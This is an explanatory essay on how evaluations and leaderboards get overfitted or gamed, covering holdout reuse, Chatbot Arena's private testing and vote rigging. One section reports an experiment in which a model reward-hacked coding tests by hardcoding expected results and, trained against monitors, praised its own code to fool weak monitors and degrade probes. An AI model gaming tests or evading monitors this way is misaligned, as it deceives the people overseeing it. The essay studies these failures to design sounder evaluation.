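Evaluation most often gets into training when developers choose between checkpoints, the copies of a model they save during training. Suppose the company saves 20 checkpoints, has pharmacists rate 400 answers from each, and releases the one with the highest score. If every checkpoint were really right 70% of the time and their scores varied independently, the highest score would still average about 74% through luck alone. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the real inflation would be smaller. Choosing this way also favours whatever pharmacists happen to like, such as answers that recommend seeing a pharmacist. Having pharmacists rate the chosen checkpoint again on new questions would remove the inflation due to luck, but the score would still reflect their preferences.

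Repeatedly checking the held-out score has a similar effect over a longer period. A developer might change the training data, check the score and keep the change if the score went up. After fifty rounds, fifty decisions based on the evaluation have shaped the model, even though it never trained on any of the evaluation's items.

Evaluation and training prompts can overlap without being identical. If an evaluation prompt is about ibuprofen and lisinopril, and a training prompt is about lisinopril and naproxen (a closely related painkiller), the model can learn how to answer the first from the second. A right answer is then weak evidence that the model can handle an interaction it wasn't trained on.

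Training and evaluation can also share raters, who bring the same habits to both. Different raters who follow the same guidelines may also have the same habits. New raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs about as often as the raters who supplied its training data did, but both groups could have shared a preference.

Training and evaluation can share a bias even when they are kept entirely separate. If a company trains on users' thumbs-up and evaluates with lay raters, and both groups like a fluent and confident tone, training will raise the held-out score by teaching the model that tone, whether or not its answers improve.

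An evaluation can fail because the model has adapted to the evaluation's particular questions and ratings, or because it has adapted to a taste that the raters would show on any questions. Statisticians have methods for limiting adaptation to particular questions, but these don't help when the model has adapted to the raters' shared taste.

### What happens when a test is reused

Statisticians call data kept out of training a holdout. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) showed how a holdout can mislead. The experiment used 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, split evenly between a training set and a holdout. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a predictor. Because the labels were random,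 no predictor could be expected to be right more than half the time on new cases, but this one appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on both sets. The analyst had used the holdout to choose attributes, so the predictor fit chance patterns in the holdout as well as in the training set.

Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which gives the analyst only indirect access to the holdout. The analyst asks a question, such as how often a predictor is right, and the algorithm calculates the answer on both the training set and the holdout. If the two answers are close, it returns the one from the training set, so the analyst learns only that the holdout roughly agrees. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout's answer with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

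Suppose a company's training raters approve 74% of a model's answers, the held-out raters approve 73%, and the threshold is four points. The developer would see 74%. If the held-out raters approved only 66%, the developer would see a number close to 66% and lose one unit of the budget.

Dwork and colleagues prove that all the answers are likely to be close to the truth as long as the budget lasts. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the guarantee requires far too many human ratings to be practical. By the formula in their proof, answering 100 questions to within five points, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence, takes about 55 million rated answers. In the coin-toss experiment, the algorithm prevented the overfitting with a holdout of only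 10,000 cases, though with settings that the proof doesn't cover. Even 10,000 expert ratings are more than most projects can afford.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) provides a weaker guarantee that is easier to achieve. It guarantees only that the best score so far is roughly right, not that each entry gets an accurate score. Blum and Hardt studied machine learning competitions, where teams submit predictions repeatedly and see a score each time. Their method, also called the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a previous best of 70% and a margin of two points, it would report 70% for an entry that scored 71%, and 74% for one that scored 74%.

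With k entries and n test items, the Ladder's error is at most proportional to the cube root of log(k)/n. If organisers report every score instead, a team can produce an error proportional to the square root of k/n. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 raises the limit on the Ladder's error by about 26%, but multiplies the error a team can produce when every score is reported by ten.

The attack requires no knowledge of the subject. A team submits random yes-or-no answers, keeps the entries that happen to score above half, and combines them by majority vote on each item. The vote adds up the entries' small advantages on the scored items. By a rough calculation, 500 random entries can produce a score of about 58% on a test of 4,000 items, while the same method stays at 50% on any other items. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on a test of that size. Ordinary reporting gave badly inflated scores, while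 the Ladder's were only slightly off.

*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder has a vulnerability that allows severe overfitting when the test is small, as human-rated tests usually are. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant controls. A company has a similar problem when several teams check their models against the same evaluation and share what they learn.

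### Why reporting less helps

Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument for limiting what developers learn, based on counting the possible results. Suppose an evaluation has 2,900 independent questions. If a developer picks a model before seeing any results, the chance that the model's score is off by more than five points is at most about one in a million.

Now suppose the developer has seen ten results, each either "pass" or "fail". These can form only 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, different patterns. If each pattern would lead the developer to try one particular model next, at most 1,024 models could come next. The chance that any of them would get a misleading score is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1%. If the developer had instead seen ten scores, each reported to a tenth of a percentage point, there would be about 10<sup>30</sup> possible patterns, and this bound would be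 useless.

Developers can see exact scores without overfitting, as long as they don't act on small differences. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who uses a test only to check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best is effectively running the Ladder by hand.

### Fresh ratings are a partial escape

The random-guessing attack works because the test has a fixed answer key, and each score reveals a little of it. Human ratings of a new model's outputs don't exist until people make them, so there is no key to recover. If the organiser also uses new questions and new raters each time, a model can't benefit from luck in an earlier round. Reusing the questions with new raters gives less protection, because developers may still work out which topics the evaluation covers.

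Fresh ratings can't correct a taste that all the raters share. Holdout theory deals only with the gap between a score on one sample of questions and the score the same kind of raters would give across all possible questions. Thresholdout wouldn't detect a shared taste, because the training raters and the held-out raters would agree.

### What studies of reused tests found

Reusing tests has done less damage than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs that researchers had been competing on for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then retested a wide range of models. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

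The ranking of the models hardly changed, which suggests that overfitting was not the main cause of the drop. Each extra point on the old tests corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The later models therefore lost the least, when they should have lost the most if researchers had mainly been adapting their models to the old photographs. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of these, the models scored almost exactly what they had on the original ImageNet test.

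*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website that shows teams a public score during the contest and ranks them at the end on private data. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers one explanation. Models tend to resemble each other, so testing many of them on the same data leads to overfitting more slowly than testing the same number of unrelated models would.

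*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows some competitions in which the public and private scores were far apart, and warns that teams can easily tune their models to the public score. It deliberately includes the competitions with the largest gaps, so they aren't typical. *MS MARCO* (2021) analyses a contest for search ranking systems. The system at the top of the public leaderboard came third or fourth on average on private queries, depending on the measure. There were only 45 private queries, so some of that drop could be chance.

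These results are reassuring about large tests with fixed answers. Human-rated evaluations are often much smaller, and a small test can become unreliable sooner with repeated use. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a contest in solving visual puzzles, whose organisers acknowledged a risk of overfitting. By 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The studies behind these results also compared old answer keys with new ones made in much the same way, so they couldn't have found a fault that both keys shared.

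### Training on one signal can weaken another

A 2026 experiment tested for feedback spillover, in which training on one signal makes other, held-out signals less useful. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on programming problems. A program earned the reward if it passed a test the model could see, so the model could cheat by writing the expected result into the program instead of solving the problem. A monitor rated how suspicious each program looked, and the researchers deducted a penalty based on its rating. They trained against one monitor at a time and kept the others out of training to test whether they became less useful.

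The researchers used six monitors. Four came from two language models, one weak and one strong, each used in two versions. One version received only the program, and the other also received the reasoning that Qwen had written first. The last two monitors were probes, small detectors that read a language model's internal activity. The researchers ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original Qwen as it processed the trained model's text, so if a probe got worse, the cause was a change in the text, not in the trained model's internal activity.

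The researchers distinguish evading a monitor from degrading it. A model evades a monitor when its cheating starts to look less suspicious. It degrades a monitor when the monitor gets worse at separating cheating from honest work. The researchers measured degradation by taking the difference between the average suspicion scores of cheating and honest programs and dividing it by the typical spread of the scores. The following example uses invented scores from 0 to 1.

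| | Cheating programs | Honest programs | Spread | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| Evaded, not degraded | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 4.0 |
| Degraded, not evaded | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.0 |

Suppose the developer flags any program that scores above 0.5. In the second row, about nine in ten cheating programs would get through, but lowering the cut-off to 0.25 would catch nearly all of them again. In the third row, the monitor would still flag nearly all the cheating programs, but also more than four-fifths of the honest ones, and no other cut-off would separate the two groups well.

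Something similar happened in one of the real runs, when the researchers trained Qwen against the weak monitor that saw its reasoning. Qwen began to call its code perfect and excellent hundreds of times, which completely fooled the weak monitors. The strong monitor that saw the reasoning gave higher suspicion ratings, but it gave them to honest programs too, because Qwen praised those in the same way. Its separation fell from 3.75 to 1.25, which means the chance that it would rate a random cheating program as more suspicious than a random honest one fell from 99.6% to 81%. The two probes could no longer tell cheating from honest work at all.

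The pattern across the runs was hard to predict. Training against a probe seemed to degrade all the language model monitors, possibly more than it degraded the other probe. Training against the weak monitors seemed to degrade the probes. Training against the strong monitors made most of the others better at spotting cheating. Qwen rarely fooled the strong monitors, but when it did, even slightly, it usually fooled the weak ones too. Held-out monitors seemed more likely to be evaded than degraded, and a new cut-off could make an evaded monitor useful again.

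The researchers describe their results as preliminary. They trained one model a few dozen times on one kind of problem, the margins of error were often wide, and most monitors got slightly worse even when no monitor was part of the training. They have little confidence in any single pairing of monitors. The result still shows that a developer can't assume a monitor stays reliable because it was left out of training.

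All the monitors were automated, so applying the result to human raters is an inference. It is plausible because the change was in the text, which people would read too. Some raters might believe a model that keeps praising its own work, and others might start to distrust everything it wrote. Either way, their ratings would become less informative, even though none of them had taken part in the training. The experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closer to testing this, despite its missing passages, because its raters judged answers from models trained on other signals.

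### Google Search

Google has long used human ratings of its search results, on a large scale, for both measurement and training. In a typical side-by-side test, a rater sees two sets of results for one query, from the current system and from a version with a proposed change. The rater judges how well the pages in each set match the query, following guidelines more than 170 pages long. Google reported making more than 4,800 improvements to Search in one year. It says the ratings help measure such changes but don't directly affect a page's rank.

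Google uses scores from human raters both to train some of its ranking models and to measure the quality of its unpaid search results, according to the opinion in *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025). In that case, the US District Court for the District of Columbia decided what Google had to do after losing an antitrust case. The opinion describes how some of the ranking models learn because part of the dispute was about which data Google should share with competitors. Two of these models, RankEmbed and a later version called RankEmbedBERT, can find a suitable page even if the query lacks some of the expected words. Their two main sources of training data are the rater scores and a percentage of 70 days of search logs, with the exact figure redacted in the public version.

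The court's finding and Google's statement can both be true. Suppose a rater gives a high score to a hospital's page about ibuprofen and lisinopril. The score becomes one of many examples from which a ranking model learns what a good match between a query and a page looks like. The model then helps rank other pages, including ones no rater has seen. Google doesn't move the hospital's page up because of its score, though the page may go up or down because of what the model learned from all its examples. Ratings also affect rankings indirectly when Google adopts a change because of a side-by-side test.

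The opinion doesn't establish whether Google keeps some ratings out of training to use for evaluation. If it uses the same guidelines for both purposes, a fault in them could affect both the ranking model and its test. Outsiders are unlikely to find out, because the plaintiffs conceded that Google wouldn't have to hand over the raters' scores. The evidence about these models came largely from testimony at the earlier trial, and Google's methods may have changed since then.

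The arrangement seems to have worked well for search. The court found that the RankEmbed models had contributed directly to Google's lead in quality, and a Google vice president testified that they particularly helped with rare queries. The models also learn from users' clicks, which have different faults from raters' scores. And a ranking model can only choose among pages that other people wrote, while a chatbot can learn to write answers that please raters.

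Website owners can, however, write pages to suit the guidelines. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), Google published the guidelines, which were once confidential, because they leaked so often. Google's John Mueller said in May 2026 that they are "not a guide for search ranking". According to the article, this is true, but the guidelines do describe the kind of page Google wants to rank, which gives website owners a reason to study them.

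A search engine that writes its own answers can learn more about what raters like. Google now puts AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above many of its search results. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025) reports that the guidelines now include examples of these summaries. Google called the update minor and said that it didn't change the rating guidance. The court found that Google trains a model for AI Overviews on "Search data", but the plaintiffs never explained what kind, so it is unclear whether Google uses raters' verdicts on AI Overviews to train the model that writes them.

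### A working arrangement

No single precaution closes every route. The table lists five that work together and the weaknesses they leave.

| Precaution | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pools of questions | Learning the answers from similar training questions | Learning what the raters like |
| Separate raters and guidelines | Learning the habits of particular raters, or faults in one set of guidelines | Learning a taste that both groups share |
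| A limit on looks | Adapting to small differences in the score | Overfitting within the permitted looks |
| A separate team or outside body holding the results | Informal looks, and pressure to run the test again | Leaks through the scores it reports |
| Scheduled replacement of questions | Gradual adaptation to a fixed set | A bias carried over into the new set |

For the medical chatbot, the company should split its questions by subject before anyone trains on them. A random split would probably put some questions about lisinopril and painkillers in both the training pool and the held-out pool. It is safer to assign all the questions about one combination of medicines to the same pool, then search for close paraphrases across the two pools. The held-out pool also needs some common and dangerous combinations, or it won't represent what patients ask.

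The held-out raters should be different people from the training raters, and preferably people who notice different things. If lay raters with leaflets supply the training ratings, pharmacists without a time limit could do the evaluation. The two groups should work from separate guidelines, written by different people. This makes the two scores somewhat less consistent with each other, but it also makes the same oversight less likely to affect both.

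Suppose each held-out set has 600 questions and pharmacists spend ten minutes on each answer. One look then takes 100 hours and costs $6,000 at $60 an hour. The company could allow four looks at each set and report only whether the model passed. For a model chosen without seeing any results, the chance that its score is off by more than seven points is at most about 0.6%. By the same counting argument, the chance is at most about 4.5% on the fourth look, after three pass-or-fail results. Seven points is a wide margin, so the pass mark should be well above the lowest accuracy the company would accept.

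The company should schedule the looks in advance. In the experiment on feedback spillover, monitors that got worse usually did so gradually, so checking during training can catch a problem earlier than a single check at the end. But when checks are frequent, developers are tempted to adjust the training until the score goes up. One compromise is that a failed check stops the run, but developers don't see the score and can't use the checks to choose between settings. Starting again after each failure still uses up looks, so the company should count all of them, including those for abandoned models.

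Someone outside the development team should hold the questions and results, because a team with a launch date has a reason to ask for another look at them. An outside body would be more independent than another department, but it needs a way to send questions to the model without adding them to the company's records of user conversations. Otherwise the company could later train on them by accident. Information about secret questions can still leak through thousands of reported scores, as the ARC Prize shows.

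Developers will also want to know why a model failed. The holder could release a few of the failed questions, which should then move permanently to the training pool. A general description, such as "misses interactions with painkillers", reveals less but still influences the next model, so the holder should log it as part of that look.

When a question set has been used as many times as allowed, the company should replace it and test one unchanged model on both the old and the new questions. The new set may be harder even if it is meant to match the old one, as Recht and colleagues found when they carefully tried to recreate a test. If the current chatbot scores 81% on the old questions and 76% on the new ones, a new chatbot that scores 79% on the new questions is probably three points better. Without the 76% score, the company would have only the 81% to compare it with, and the new chatbot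 would seem two points worse.

These precautions don't protect the evaluation from biases that the training raters and the held-out raters share, or from text that has become harder for anyone to judge. The company therefore needs to check the held-out raters as well as the model. Each time it replaces the model, a few specialists could establish which of the new model's answers are right, and the company could compare the held-out raters' scores for right and wrong answers. If the gap has narrowed since the last replacement, passing the evaluation is weaker evidence that a model's answers are right, even if nobody has broken the rules.

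## Public leaderboards built on votes

A public leaderboard publishes scores every week and lets anyone rate outputs, whereas a company that follows all the precautions above shows its held-out scores to almost nobody. The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. They later renamed it LMArena, and it is now a company called Arena.

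### How the ranking works

On Arena, a visitor types any prompt and votes between two anonymous answers or declares a tie, and then the site reveals the models' names. Arena turns the votes into Bradley-Terry ratings and publishes the ranks. It now also shows a "rank spread", the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have given the margins of error. Models that a company hasn't released yet appear under codenames.

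LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site at the time, explained that fixed tests tend to leak into training data, whereas Arena constantly gets new prompts from real people. But the voters are untrained, and nobody checks whether they know the right answer. If the man with the sore back voted for the fluent ibuprofen answer, his vote would count as much as a pharmacist's.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the site became the standard way to compare chatbots, with great influence on the press and the industry. Companies compete for first place. In November 2024, a Google model took the lead on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th, and another Google model on the 21st.

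Ratings near the top are also very close. ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists the ratings for the week of 5 October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led with 1,525 points, and the models in second to tenth place had between 1,494 and 1,507. An extra 11 points would have lifted the tenth model to third, and an 11-point lead means winning only 51.6% of votes instead of 50%. A developer can therefore gain a lot of publicity from a very small change in the votes.

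### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues combined several sources of data on about 2 million battles, the site's term for comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals.

Singh and colleagues' most serious complaint was that a developer could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under codenames, see how each scored, and publish only the best. They collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta's 27 were on the site in March, just before the company released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

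They also found that some developers got far more data than others. Each battle sends a visitor's prompt to two models, so a developer learns more about what visitors ask when its models appear more often. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7%. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from the start-up Reka. The site had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired.

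Past prompts are useful because many of the same prompts are submitted again. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To test whether such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with a different share of Arena data in each training mix. GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

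| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues concluded that developers with more Arena data could overfit to the leaderboard without improving their models in general.

### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed most of this. The company said any developer could test as many private versions as the site had room for, and that large companies tested more because they built more. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

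LMArena also denied having an unstated policy, noting that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, so a small developer reading the old rules might not have realised that was allowed. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later stated this and added that developers would privately receive up to 20% of the votes on a tested model.

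The disagreement about data shares is partly about definitions. LMArena objected to a claim that open-source models accounted for only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the share of open models at 40.9%. The 8.8% figure covers only fully open-source models. With open-weight models included, Singh and colleagues estimate the share at 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. The company didn't dispute that it showed some models more often than others. It said it favoured the best models, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

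LMArena pointed out that the 112% gain in the training experiment involved no human votes, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and a model as its judge. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. That correlation may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts, which could improve more on ArenaHard than with voters. The experiment does show that training on Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts, at least as judged by GPT-4o. It doesn't rule out a real improvement, because a multiple-choice test can't measure whether a model has become more useful in conversation.

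The largest disagreement was over how much private testing can raise a score. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer that tests many versions and keeps the best. In one passage they give the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions, and in another as about 50 points for 20. LMArena replied that the size of the gain depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. In its own simulation, which used identical models and started from real Arena data, the best of 50 scored only about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. The company said even this bias would disappear as new votes came in.

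### How much luck adds

Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model. Each copy's score will be a little too high or too low by chance. If the errors follow a bell curve, any one copy has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard errors above its true rating. The chance that all ten do is 0.933<sup>10</sup>, or about 50%. So about half the time, the highest-scoring copy will score at least 1.5 standard errors too high.

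In the October 2026 ratings, models with 4,000 to 6,300 votes had margins of error of 8 or 9 points. That implies a margin of about 11 points at 3,000 votes, or a standard error of about 5.6. The table shows how far the highest-scoring copy would, on average, score above its true rating.

| Identical copies tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess in points at 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
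| 2 | 0.56 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 11 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 13 |

LMArena's estimate of 11 points for 50 copies is therefore about right, and luck alone can't explain a gain of 100 points. Luck matters more with fewer votes, because cutting the number of votes to a quarter doubles the standard error.

Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena objected that the researchers had left out the margins of error, which were about 20 points each and overlapped. The paper now includes them, and the difference is well within what chance would produce. But the overlap doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would have moved past four competitors by luck.

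LMArena is also right that new votes remove this bias, but how quickly they do so depends on whether the site keeps the old ones. If a model starts 11 points too high after 3,000 private votes and the site keeps those votes, the model would still be about 7 points too high after 2,000 new votes. Reducing the bias to about 1 point would take 27,000 new votes. If the site scored the released model on new votes alone, the bias would be gone immediately, though the score would be less precise until enough votes came in. In its reply, LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. The label warns readers about the bias, but the launch publicity may be over by the time it is removed.

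### What new votes don't remove

Developers normally test versions with different training, not identical copies, and voters really do like some versions better. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note supporting LMArena's reply, says Singh and colleagues confuse these real differences with luck. It argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model, so choosing a version that is really better isn't a problem.

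But a version that voters like better may not be better in other ways. Suppose 27 versions of a medical chatbot are equally accurate but differ in charm, and charm alone makes their true Arena ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each measured rating also has a standard error of 5.6 points from luck. The version with the highest score would be about 42 points above average, and only about 3 of those points would be luck. New voters would find the same version charming, so after a new round of votes the developer would lose those 3 points but keep the other 39, with no improvement in accuracy.

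If the versions differed in accuracy instead, and voters noticed, choosing among them the same way would yield a better model. A developer can't tell from the votes alone which has happened, even after Arena adjusts for length and formatting.

In their second real test, which is closer to how a developer would use the site, Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better on some internal tests. One scored 1,097 and the other 1,059, with nine models in between. Given the margins of error, chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 3% of the time. Voters therefore probably did prefer the higher-scoring version, but whether it was also more accurate or more useful is unknown.

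LMArena is right that Singh and colleagues overstate the effect of luck. But private testing did give an advantage to the developers who used it, and readers of the leaderboard could not see how many versions a developer had tried. LMArena's claim that any substantial gain must come from a better model is less convincing, because it treats voters' preferences as the definition of quality. Even if every developer had tested equally often, the competition would still have favoured whatever appeals to voters.

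### Llama 4 Maverick

A model tuned for voters can differ from the one a company releases. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 and advertised the high Arena score of a version of its Maverick model. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer that had tested 27 private versions made one public in second place. People soon noticed that the advertised version wasn't the one Meta had made available for download.

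In a statement on 8 April (quoted in Willison, 2025), the site's organisers said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added that Meta's interpretation of the rules didn't match what they expected of developers. They published more than 2,000 of the battles, said they would test the downloadable version, and promised to update their rules. A few days later, TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version had ranked 32nd.

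More votes wouldn't have corrected the original rank, because voters did prefer the customised model. The mistake was applying its score to a different model. The drop to 32nd suggests that tuning for votes can move a model far up the leaderboard, and that a rank means little unless the company releases the model that voters judged. The drop doesn't prove that the customised version gave worse answers, since people outside Meta couldn't test it properly.

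### Arena's rules and customers in late 2026

Arena has since closed this gap. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* gives the rules as of late October 2026. A developer that shows a model on Arena before its public release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. The model must also stay available for at least 30 days.

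Arena's April rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let developers choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, for a public model under test. The October 2026 version no longer mentions this option. Leaving it out seems sensible, because a developer could use the prompt to make a model's tone more appealing to voters.

Arena has adopted only some of what Singh and colleagues recommended:

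| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Only the developer gets the score of an unreleased version, and it can withdraw the version early |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit beyond what the system can handle |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule, but Arena may retire a model when cheaper and better ones are available |
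| Show models more often when their ratings are uncertain | Each public model usually has an equal chance, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Yes |

Arena still marks a score as preliminary until the released model has enough new votes, but it no longer specifies in its rules how many are enough or whether it then drops the old votes. The largest omission is the number of versions the developer tested privately. A reader who knew that a model was the best of 27 could allow for luck and judge how hard its developer had searched for something voters liked. Arena could publish that number without revealing anything about the rejected versions.

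Arena's business has grown quickly. It became a company in April 2025 and began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers that September. Roof and Drew name OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among its customers in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. By June 2026, paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year, according to The Next Web (2026). UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports a second large funding round later in the year, after one of $150 million in January.

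Arena sells services to some of the companies it ranks. This isn't evidence that it favours them, and it publishes its ranking code and part of its data so that outsiders can check the results. But the companies with the most to gain from private testing now also pay Arena for evaluations, which makes it harder for Arena to strictly limit that testing.

In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which rates new models while they wait for human votes. According to Arena, a reward model trained on past votes compares the new model's answers with those of other models, and the site computes a score from the results in the usual way. This is faster and cheaper, but a developer that used AutoEval to choose between many versions of a model would be selecting for the reward model's errors as well as for voters' taste. Human votes collected afterwards would expose the errors, but they would not show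 how far the developer had selected for taste.

### False votes

Researchers have estimated how many false votes a developer's supporters or rivals would need to cast to change a model's rank. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) ran simulations with about 1.7 million past votes in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* and found that a few hundred false votes could be enough. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), who included some of Arena's founders, put the number at roughly a thousand in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Zhao, Rush and Goyal estimated in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) that a model could move by up to five places if 10% of votes were careless or malicious.

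These numbers are small because the ratings are close together. If a model wins half of 3,000 honest votes, 100 false votes in its favour would raise its win rate to 51.6% and its rating by about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would gain as much by luck. A model with 80,000 honest votes would need about 2,600 false ones for the same gain, so new models, which have fewer votes, are the easiest to raise this way. The studies were simulations, so they don't show how often people cast false votes.

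The main defences make false votes harder to cast and easier to detect. A site can require people to log in, check that they are human, limit how often each person votes, and look for accounts whose votes differ sharply from everyone else's. It should also discard votes on conversations in which a model reveals its name. Stricter checks may make the voters less typical of the public, because some honest visitors won't bother to log in.

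### Giving developers a reason to improve

Even with honest votes and no private testing, developers will concentrate on whatever the leaderboard measures. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how an evaluator could make broad improvement the best way to get a high score. It describes a game between a developer that wants a good score and an evaluator that wants a model to be good at everything people need. Each knows about only some of the relevant tasks. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score, the developer builds a model, and then the evaluator tests it.

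If people need ten equally important skills but an evaluator can test only four, and it publishes those four, a developer with a limited budget will spend all of it on them. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published test that misses some tasks can reliably avoid this problem. If the evaluator keeps its tests private and picks one at random, the developer's best strategy is to do well on average across everything it thinks might be tested. A developer that believes all ten skills might be tested will work on all ten, including the six the evaluator cannot test.

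This advantage wears off as the developer sees which tasks come up. In their model, the limit on how far the developer's choices can drift from what people need grows in proportion to:

tasks revealed so far / (tasks revealed so far + all possible tasks)

With 1,000 possible tasks and 20 revealed each week, this fraction reaches a half after 50 weeks. Revealing 4 a week would keep it to about a sixth over the same period, but a score based on 4 tasks has a standard error more than twice as large. An evaluator therefore has to choose between precise scores and keeping the developer uncertain.

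It can ease this trade-off by repeatedly adding the kinds of task it has been missing, which users' complaints or systematic audits might reveal. The developer's knowledge of the old tests then becomes less useful. As the tests cover more of what people need, preparing for them also does more to improve the model for its users. New questions about the same four skills wouldn't have this effect, because the developer could still ignore the other six.

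Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which they sorted by eight underlying skills. The evaluator initially covered only four of these. If it never added the missing skills, the model's usefulness fell further and further short of the best possible over 200 rounds. If it did add them, the gap grew at first and then shrank. Results were worst when many tasks were revealed and missing skills were added slowly. The researchers say many real benchmarks work this way.

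No real developers took part, and the result depends on what developers believe an evaluator might test. The mathematics also requires the evaluator to score each task correctly, which is a large assumption when voters supply the scores.

Arena gets new prompts all the time, but mostly from the same kinds of visitor. Singh and colleagues note that in one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer. Arena has started to measure other things. According to its *Product Changelog*, in October 2026 it added an index of how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute things falsely, or claim to have finished work that they haven't. It could also recruit voters, such as nurses or historians, who ask different questions. If more patients asked about their medicines, developers would have more reason to work on medical answers.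 But if those patients couldn't tell which answer was right, developers could still win their votes with answers that were fluent but wrong.

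## Finding out whether a rating has been gamed

When a model gets more votes or a higher approval rate, its answers may have improved, its wrong answers may have become more convincing, or the raters may have become less careful. A developer can't tell which of these has happened from the approval rate alone, so every new version needs further checks.

### Checks for each new version

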